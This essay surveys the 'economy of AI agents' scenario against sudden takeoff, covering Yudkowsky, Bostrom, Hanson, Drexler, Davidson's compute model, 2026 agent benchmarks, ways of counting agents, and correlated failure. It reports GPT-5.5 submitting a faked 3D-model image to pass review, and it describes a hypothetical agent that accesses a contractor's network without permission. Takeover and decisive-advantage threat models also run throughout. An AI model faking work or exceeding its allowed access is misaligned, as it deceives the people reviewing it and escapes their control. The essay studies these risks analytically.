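# The economy-of-agents scenario: advanced AI that spreads gradually instead of arriving in one sudden takeoff

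## What an economy of AI agents is and where the idea came from

An economy of AI agents is a world in which very many AI systems, working for different people, firms and governments, do much of the work, trade and decision-making. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of two people who want to book the same accommodation for the same dates, one mainly to be near the beach and the other mainly for public transport. Their personal AI assistants, which know these preferences, negotiate through a third agent that handles the booking. One assistant eventually gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. In another example, a robot offers a second robot a fee to do a job nearby, and the second robot first buys advice from an online agent on whether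 the price is fair. In the economy-of-agents scenario, advanced AI arrives as dealings like these multiply until they make up a large part of economic and political life. No single system or event determines the outcome.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. An agent might compare hotels, bargain and pay for a room, unlike a chatbot that only recommends one. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) quote a more ambitious instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do that, an agent would have to plan, buy, sell and make agreements with others, mostly unsupervised.

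The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Economists already use the word for, say, a shareholder who employs a manager. Developers cannot specify in advance how an AI agent should behave in every situation, just as a contract cannot cover every situation a manager will meet. Developers train agents to score well on some objective, but the resulting behaviour may differ from what anyone intended. In Hadfield and Koh's words, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The relationship is also more complicated than that between a shareholder and a manager, because one company usually trains the agent and somebody else gives it instructions.

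Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, how to measure its speed, and whether one project or many would end up with power.

### Four claims that can come apart

The scenario combines four claims:

1. Many AI systems become highly capable, and none is far ahead of all the others.
2. These systems serve different principals, whose interests differ.
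3. Capability spreads through use and trade, because developers sell or publish what they build.
4. Influence over important decisions shifts over months or years.

Any of these could be true while another is false. A single government could run a million capable agents for itself, which would satisfy the first claim but not the second. The reverse is also possible. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity but not act as a unit, because different parties control them. A company might sell versions of its system to many organisations, each of which adapts its version to its own goals.

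The third claim fails if a leading developer keeps its best system to itself. Grace doubts that developers will find this choice hard, since circumstances will probably make either selling the system or keeping it clearly better. The inventor of writing, for example, would have gained little by keeping it private to seize power. The fourth claim could fail even with many competing systems, if they improved each other within weeks. It could also hold even if the first claim eventually fails, since a project that grows somewhat faster than its rivals for long enough ends up far ahead without any sudden jump. Evidence that AI products sell widely therefore supports the third claim but does not show how fast the change will be.

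### The single takeoff

The contrasting idea of a sudden takeoff is older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an "intelligence explosion."

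Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's argument into a question about returns on investment, asking how much additional ability an AI gains when it spends its ability on improving AI. Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. At *k* = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to watch it and shut it down. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the example shows how much can depend on a small difference in returns and on how soon they arrive.

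The paper distinguishes three cases for AI. If *k* is below one, each round of improvement yields less than the last and progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI systems take on a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually. Most improvement in AI then comes from the world economy as a whole, and very little from any one system improving itself. This middle case, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is close to the economy of agents.

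Yudkowsky expected the remaining case, in which returns are large and quick. The first system to sustain its own improvement rewrites its software, acquires more hardware and gets far ahead of everyone else. He argued from human evolution that large gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder to get, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He added that no human discovery so far, from farming to computers, has let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make the equivalent improvements to itself.

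Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the picture its fullest form. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, explains, Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as effort divided by difficulty:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

At first, human developers supply the effort to improve the system. Past a "crossover" point, the effort comes mainly from the system itself, so it increases as the system becomes more capable. If effort is proportional to intelligence, then intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty of improving the system stays constant, and faster than exponentially when the difficulty falls.

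The rest of the argument concerns how far the leading project is ahead of the next. Leading technology projects have historically been ahead by a few months to a few years, according to Grace's summary of the book. A six-month lead means little if takeoff lasts twenty years. But if takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins and may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let it dominate all other actors. Bostrom thought such a project could go on to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body for the whole world. He did not rule out a takeoff lasting decades, but considered a shorter one more likely.

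Hanson had been disputing this with Yudkowsky since 2008, when they debated it on a blog. The debate was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. After reading Bostrom, Hanson restated his objection on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many well-made parts, so "there's no one place to improve it". He also argued that a small project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world, which is also trying as hard as it can. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and imagined a blacksmith forging an industry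 in his workshop and threatening the town with it.

In a note that Grace published, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he found conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that a project could dominate with a much smaller increase, by stealing or by taking control of armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force, unless the jump in capability was abrupt enough to catch the world unprepared.

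Some of Hanson's supporting evidence is weak. He relied partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended two decades earlier, and he expected software to need centuries to rival human abilities. Hadfield and Koh record that by May 2025 OpenAI had released Codex, an agent that carries out multi-step software engineering by itself. But a bad forecast about timing does not refute Hanson's argument about where improvement happens, which depends on whether improvements leak from one project to another.

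Yudkowsky also thinks the outcome depends on whether AI projects can copy each other's methods. The richest country does not pull ever further ahead of the others, because knowledge crosses borders. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not pass between species. AI projects would be in the same position as those early humans and chimpanzees if their designs were too different or too secret to copy. Yudkowsky adds that sharing would hardly matter if the returns were large enough, for example if one simple trick produced superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery. He also warns that a takeoff shared among many AI systems could still exclude people, since a better algorithm passes easily between machines but cannot be installed in a human brain.

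### Hanson's emulations and Drexler's services

Two book-length works describe what a world without a single winner might look like, and neither matches the economy of agents in every respect.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software. Employers can then train one emulation, or "em", for a job and copy it a million times. Competition among the copies pushes wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Biological humans are displaced through the labour market, without a takeover, and live comfortably at the margins of a society that no longer needs their work.

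The em world has many actors, but Hanson estimates that its economy would double every few weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. Ems also differ from the agents in the holiday example because they mostly work for their own wages. They are people of a kind, with their own interests, so they are largely their own principals.

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI will develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a task, and that the collection can become superintelligent without any one system being a general mind with goals of its own. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. In his example, a translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but still only translate text.

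Drexler keeps Good's feedback loop but spreads it across a whole industry of tools, tests and developers, so no system has to rewrite itself. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the tasks of AI research. Self-improvement is therefore no reason to expect a single winner. Progress need not be slow, though, and Drexler says outright that this kind of basic research could be fast.

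Drexler also argued that self-transforming general agents would offer no compelling value, because services could do whatever people might want such agents for. The industry has since moved towards agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a shift in AI development towards systems that take a general instruction and work out the plan themselves. This does not clearly refute Drexler, since his scheme counts task-focused agents as services and he was mainly concerned with agents that modify themselves without limit. Still, an agent told simply to make money has a more open-ended goal than a translation service does. The economy of agents is a version of Drexler's picture in which many of the services pursue such open-ended goals for their customers.

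### Dafoe's three perspectives and structural risk

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives on advanced AI. From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is one or a few systems vastly more capable than people, as in the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In the ecology perspective, for which Dafoe cites Hanson and Drexler, there is instead a diverse global population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even quite ordinary systems can change wages, the cost of surveillance or the stability of nuclear deterrence. Most economists and policy analysts take this last perspective.

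Dafoe treats these perspectives as compatible, since a superintelligence might emerge in a world that ordinary AI has already changed. He argues that a single superintelligent system would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but that one could also happen without such a system, and that people who look only for that system will miss other routes. The economy of agents belongs mainly to the ecology perspective but also draws heavily on the third.

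The other routes involve what Dafoe calls structural risk, a term he had already used in Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system does harm that its developers did not intend but could in principle have prevented. In both cases, a person or group close to the event could have averted it by behaving better or taking more care. Structural risk is harm for which no single actor is to blame, because it comes from the incentives and circumstances that everyone faces. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, none of which a single engineer or motorist could have prevented by being more careful.

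The holiday assistants could cause structural harm in an economy of agents. In early experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If such assistants bargain over everything, all day, people who can afford the best ones may steadily gain at the expense of those who cannot. This could happen even if nobody misused an assistant and every assistant worked as designed. Real cases will often have mixed causes. For example, an engineer who skips a safety test because a competitor is about to launch may cause an accident, but the competitive pressure behind it is structural.

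Economists took up the subject in 2025 because developers had begun to release agents that could act in markets, such as OpenAI's web-browsing Operator. Until then, Hadfield and Koh observe, economics had mostly treated AI as a tool that firms add to production. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected that, without deliberate design, a vast agent economy would form that was so closely connected to the human economy that a crash could spread from agents' markets to humans'.

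## What gradual means: speed, continuity and spread

Writers on the economy of agents usually describe it as gradual. They may mean that progress in AI has no sudden jumps, that it takes a long time, or that people start using AI widely along the way. A takeoff can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Continuity means that progress follows the trend extrapolated from earlier data. According to *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, an essay on an AI safety forum, this implies that no single project suddenly builds an AI far more competent than everyone else's. Continuous progress can still be fast, because the trend can be steep. Speed is how quickly progress happens in calendar time, and diffusion is the spread of an existing AI capability into use.

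An AI takeoff can be gradual by being slow, continuous or widely spread, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. A company's AI systems might improve for a year along a steep but familiar trend until they outperform people at nearly every task, and the company might use them only for its own research. That progress would be continuous, but fast and confined to the company. A secret government programme might instead take thirty years, stalling for most of them and advancing through two breakthroughs that nobody could have predicted from earlier data. That takeoff would be slow, but neither continuous nor widely spread. Or a developer might discover a training method worth a decade of ordinary progress and sell the resulting system to half the world's firms within months. AI would then be in wide use after a fast, discontinuous change.

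*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three moments that forecasters often confuse. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then becomes part of widely used products, and later measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

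American factories had been adopting electricity for two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that AI will take as long, because software spreads almost instantly over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable systems might also help firms adopt them.

### Christiano's doubling criterion

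In 2018 Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year also at least doubles over any four years of growth that include that year.

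Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), while output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, which would double it in about 23 years.

Suppose that two world economies each start with an output of 100 and each have a year of 100% growth in year five:

| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after year 4 | Output after year 5 | Takeoff |
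|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 207 | 415 | slow |
| 5% a year | 122 | 243 | fast |

In the economy that grew by 20% a year, output had already more than doubled, by a factor of 2.07, before the explosive year. In the other, it had grown by a factor of only 1.22, which would have looked like a good but recognisable boom.

The economy with the "slow" takeoff is also the larger of the two at every date. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word for a related reason. A smooth takeoff could end sooner than a sharp one because developers use AI to build better AI from early on. In a sharp takeoff, they don't seriously do this until late.

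Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past economic growth. World output has never doubled in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate. Bostrom used "slow" differently. He measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence rather than growth in output, and called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and moderate if it lasted months or years.

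*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a simple case. Suppose AI can replace people in any job, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much, because the total rises from twice human output to four times. Four years before that, AI was producing almost nothing. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before the year it doubles. Output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion, even though annual growth went from 6% to 100% in five years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years beforehand, and the takeoff would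 count as fast.

Christiano extended the criterion to other periods, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which makes it possible to look for historical precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* compared estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other probable case lies between 10,000 and 4000 BC and appears to coincide with the beginning of farming. Records from these early dates are thin. By this relative standard, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, because growth had already been speeding up before it.

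Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and a somewhat worse version of transformative AI would already be very valuable. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky objected to both the forecast and the framing. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Output would then never double in a year, so Christiano's criterion could not classify the event.

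Another problem is that the criterion mixes how fast AI improves with how widely people use it. A system that stays inside a laboratory adds almost nothing to world output, so a takeoff counts as slow only if firms use fairly powerful AI widely enough to double the economy before much more powerful AI arrives. If regulators or cautious managers held back the weaker systems but not the stronger ones, a slow takeoff could become a fast one even if AI improved at the same rate.

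### Davidson's compute-centric model

A takeoff can be continuous and still last only a few years. Davidson (2023) estimated how long one might last in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the task and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. The measure therefore describes what firms could automate, whether or not they have done so. At the 20% mark, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

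The model treats AI development as a matter of accumulating "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used to train a system with the quality of the training methods:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to get from the 20% mark to systems that can do everything. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a factor of nearly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested a factor of only about 100.

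He then estimated how quickly developers would cover that distance. With human effort alone, he expected larger budgets, better chips and better software to raise effective compute about threefold a year on average. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

AI can shorten this by doing part of the research. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, researchers can spend all their time on the other half and finish it twice as fast. Automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), provided that AI keeps pace on its share. Output can rise further if AI labour is plentiful, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Davidson estimated that automating half the tasks would multiply output by between two and eight in total. Faster research then leads to AI that can do more of the research. Automation also raises world output, which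 increases the money available for training. With these effects included, Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a takeoff of about five years.

Because the inputs were so uncertain, Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different combinations of them. The median takeoff lasted about three years, with a tenth of takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5. The median was lower than five years partly because he excluded combinations implying that AI could already automate a noticeable share of the economy, which ruled out many of the largest distances. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

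Davidson assumed in his model that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, so none of these takeoffs contains a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but fast and terrifying. Davidson separately put the chance of a real discontinuity, meaning more than ten years of ordinary progress at once, at about 6%. After adjusting for this and for delays that the model leaves out, he kept a median takeoff time of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He also expected superintelligence within a year of AI that could do every cognitive task, unless people deliberately slowed down.

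In the simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years five years before full automation becomes possible, 2.4 years with two years to go, and about eight months with one year to go. Interpolating between these medians gives a path close to the border between slow and fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. Davidson thought the simulated growth was too fast because, in the model, firms use each new AI system as soon as it exists.

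The three-year estimate depends heavily on its inputs. When Davidson assumed that human-level AI would need about 100,000 times less training than in his main estimate, the median fell to 1.7 years. Sarma and colleagues note that the assumptions about how far and how fast AI can replace researchers largely determine the model's output and are as uncertain as its other assumptions. They add that nobody has systematically replicated the model. The model gives more reason to doubt that continuous progress must take decades than to expect it to take three years.

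Later work has not replaced the estimate directly. Analysts who put newer data into compute-based models now get human-level AI around 2030 instead of 2040, according to Sarma and colleagues. This changes the arrival date, but in Davidson's model AI that is easier to build also tends to have a shorter takeoff. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, modelled a later stage, in which AI has fully taken over AI research and improves its own software. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and did not put much faith in its specific numbers.

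### Capability and use in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025). Half of the projects took a human professional more than 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*AI打工大排行*, 2026). Human reviewers compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

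The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 16.1%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting in which the model uses more computation on each task. Over the period, the score doubled about every three months.

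It is harder to decide whether this progress was continuous. The record rose from 4.2% to 16.1% with the July results, partly because of changes in how the agents worked. In the new set-up, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend on each project, while the other models had $50. A change in set-up can therefore look like a sudden improvement in the underlying model, and a year of scores is a short trend to extrapolate from.

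Adoption figures are much less dramatic. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cited US Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

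These figures fit the view that capability is running ahead of use, but they do not show how far ahead. The index counts finished projects, while the Census Bureau counts firms, so a company that drafts a few emails with AI counts as a user just like one that has handed its accounts to agents. Gallup's figures are for the third quarter and McKinsey's survey appeared in August, so neither could reflect a model released in November. McKinsey's flat 37% also does not show whether the companies that already saw an effect are now seeing a larger one.

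The gap could exist even if managers were neither slow nor overcautious. Fable 5.2 outperforms its rivals only at high effort, where it is very expensive despite a price cut, according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026). An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects also fails on most of them, and somebody has to find the failures, which can take expertise. In one 3D-modelling project, 新智元 reports, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of its 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the file and inspecting the geometry. Automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

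The effects of AI could still arrive quickly even if adoption has been slow so far. Economists have found that general-purpose technologies often need years of investment in training and reorganisation before they raise measured productivity, so weak early figures are compatible with a large effect later. More capable agents may need less of that preparation, and firms could then adopt them quickly. Davidson expected delays in deployment to shorten the time between AI that visibly adds trillions of dollars to the economy and AI that could overpower humanity. He thought it plausible that the dangerous systems would come first.

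## One system or many: how to count agents

Like "gradual", "many agents" is ambiguous. It can mean many running copies, distinct models, principals or owners, and a world can have a huge number of one and very few of another.

A model is the trained network that does an agent's reasoning, and a company can run many copies of it at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) counted each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of sessions each chip can run. With today's most capable models, those chips could run roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.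 With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, all copies of one model.

The other two counts, of principals and owners, concern people and organisations. Owners are those who control the systems the agents run on, and who can therefore alter the agents or switch them off. A customer who rents an agent is its principal but not its owner. Three cases show how far the counts can diverge:

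| Case | Running copies | Distinct models | Principals | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's model serves a million customers | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| A developer runs a thousand copies for its own research | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four specialised agents produce a report together | 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

The million customers may want incompatible things, and copies of the same model will then bargain against each other on their behalf. In that respect there are a million agents. But the developer can change all the copies with one update, and any flaw in the model is present in every copy.

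The developer's thousand research agents are more like one large team than an economy, because they serve a single set of aims. If they pulled far ahead of every rival, the result would be the single takeoff that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, even with a thousand agents involved. There is already a small-scale precedent for such a team, with all its agents working for OpenAI. The company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that people widely attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents.

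The four specialised agents are harder to classify, because they may be able to produce the report only as a group.

### Identifying an agent in law

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends a group of small, cheap Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby networks. The Qwen agents consult a mapping service that has AI agents of its own. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the copy of Claude that authorised the connection.

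The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a human principal, much as banks must know who is behind an account. A court can then ask whether a user or developer was careless. "Thick" identity identifies a lasting AI agent with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can change what the agent itself does.

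They think thin identity is not enough because careful people will often be unable to predict what their agents do. They compare this to a shop employee who commits murder at work. If the law could punish only the employer, it would do little to prevent such crimes, because the employer usually cannot see them coming, while the employee can choose not to commit them.

A penalty works only if it affects whatever made the decision. Shutting down one copy would hardly deter a group whose other copies keep pursuing the same goal, but confiscating money the whole group needs might. Agents that share goals and resources can therefore count as one for the purpose of deterrence, even if they run on different models. Arbel and colleagues propose that such groups hold their resources through a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems.

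This requires agents whose goals persist from one task to the next. An agent that exists for twenty minutes and keeps no money or memory has little for a court to take away. For agents like the Qwens, the law would probably have to rely on tracing the people who deployed them.

### Correlated failure

The number of distinct models matters because copies of one model can all fail at once. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many agents fail together for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 agents receive an unusual input and each has a 1% chance of failing on it. On average ten agents fail, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, more than twenty agents fail less than once in 500 such events. If the agents instead share one model, and there is a 1% chance that the input triggers a flaw in it, then usually none fail, but 1% of the time all 1,000 do.

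An economy could also divide the agents among five models whose flaws are independent of each other:

| Arrangement of 1,000 agents | Average failures | Chance that at least 200 fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Five models, 200 agents each | 10 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared model | 10 | 1% | 1% |

With five models, large failures are more frequent but smaller. That is an improvement if damage grows faster than the number of agents that fail at once, which is likely in practice. If 200 of a hospital system's 1,000 scheduling agents fail, the other 800 can take over some of their work, but if all 1,000 fail, none are left to do so.

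The risk of total failure also accumulates as the agents sharing one model meet more unusual inputs. If each of a hundred different inputs has an independent 1% chance of causing total failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Even partial correlation makes a large difference. If the failures of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance in the number of failures among *n* agents, each with failure probability *p*, is

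variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when failures are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 32.

Copies of one model share its flaws, but they fail together only if they meet the same trigger, and a million customers usually make different requests. A market crash or a malicious web page that many agents read is more dangerous because it reaches all of them. But a shared flaw is easier to repair, since the developer can fix every copy by fixing one model.

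There are economic reasons to expect agents to be similar. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has one will prefer to deploy more copies rather than train a new model for each use. Most organisations will rent or adapt an existing model. Even a government that refuses to depend on foreign AI has reason to copy a training method that has already worked, because a failed attempt at a new one would be expensive. Developers who use one AI system to build the next may also pass on its faults.

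The shared fault could lie in what the agents are trying to do. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. If most agents descend from one model, nearly all of them may be intent-aligned, or almost none. Whether the first highly capable model is aligned could then matter almost as much as in a sudden takeoff, even if its descendants spread over many years.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether agents with the same origin would share the same aims. Firms fine-tune models, or train them further for particular jobs, and this might give two such agents different aims. Others reply that fine-tuning mostly determines which task a general system performs and leaves its underlying aims alone. Nobody has settled how far this holds for very capable agents. Developers who saw early agents misbehave could also train later ones differently. Agents with similar designs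 can therefore differ in how well aligned they are, and two misaligned agents can have different aims.

### Who supplies the models

A few companies supply the most capable models. The AI newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google's best model close behind. Hardware is concentrated too. The United States received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022, and China received about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

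Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, widen the choice of models. In September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its developer released the weights a month earlier. The gap shrinks with each major open release and then grows until the next. Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

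Other measurements give longer delays. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, with earlier closed models on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

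A gap of three to ten months is short compared with the three-year takeoff in Davidson's median estimate. But Davidson also gave about a 10% chance that takeoff would last a few months at most, in which case the leading closed models could complete the takeoff before the open ones caught up.

Open weights add owners faster than they add models. If a thousand firms download Kimi, it gains a thousand new owners who can each modify their copies or switch them off, but there is still one model. Many open models are available, but Interconnects describes their adoption as "brutally concentrated". Correlated failures could also be harder to fix than with a closed model, because the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

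### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. A second Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), argues that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. Its argument has four premises.

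The first is specialisation. AI systems have uneven skills and can solve a very hard problem but fail at an easy one. Developers also surround models with tools, instructions and fixed procedures for a particular field, which improves an agent's work there but can make it worse elsewhere. This produces agents with complementary skills. As further evidence that single agents fall short, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best models now can. By September 2026, Mozilla estimated that closed models could complete tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours, with open models about four months behind. The twelve-hour figure comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

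The second premise is that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms choose cheaper models that are good enough. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise predicts that firms will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, and that this will draw investment into efficient models for particular fields.

The third premise is that somebody or something can route each task to a suitable agent. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. A network might not need a coordinator if agents could find each other and buy the skills they lacked.

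Finally, the agents need common communication standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol are early examples. Without such standards, each connection may need its own engineering work, which would keep the network sparse. If connecting agents comes to take almost no work, the network could become dense very quickly.

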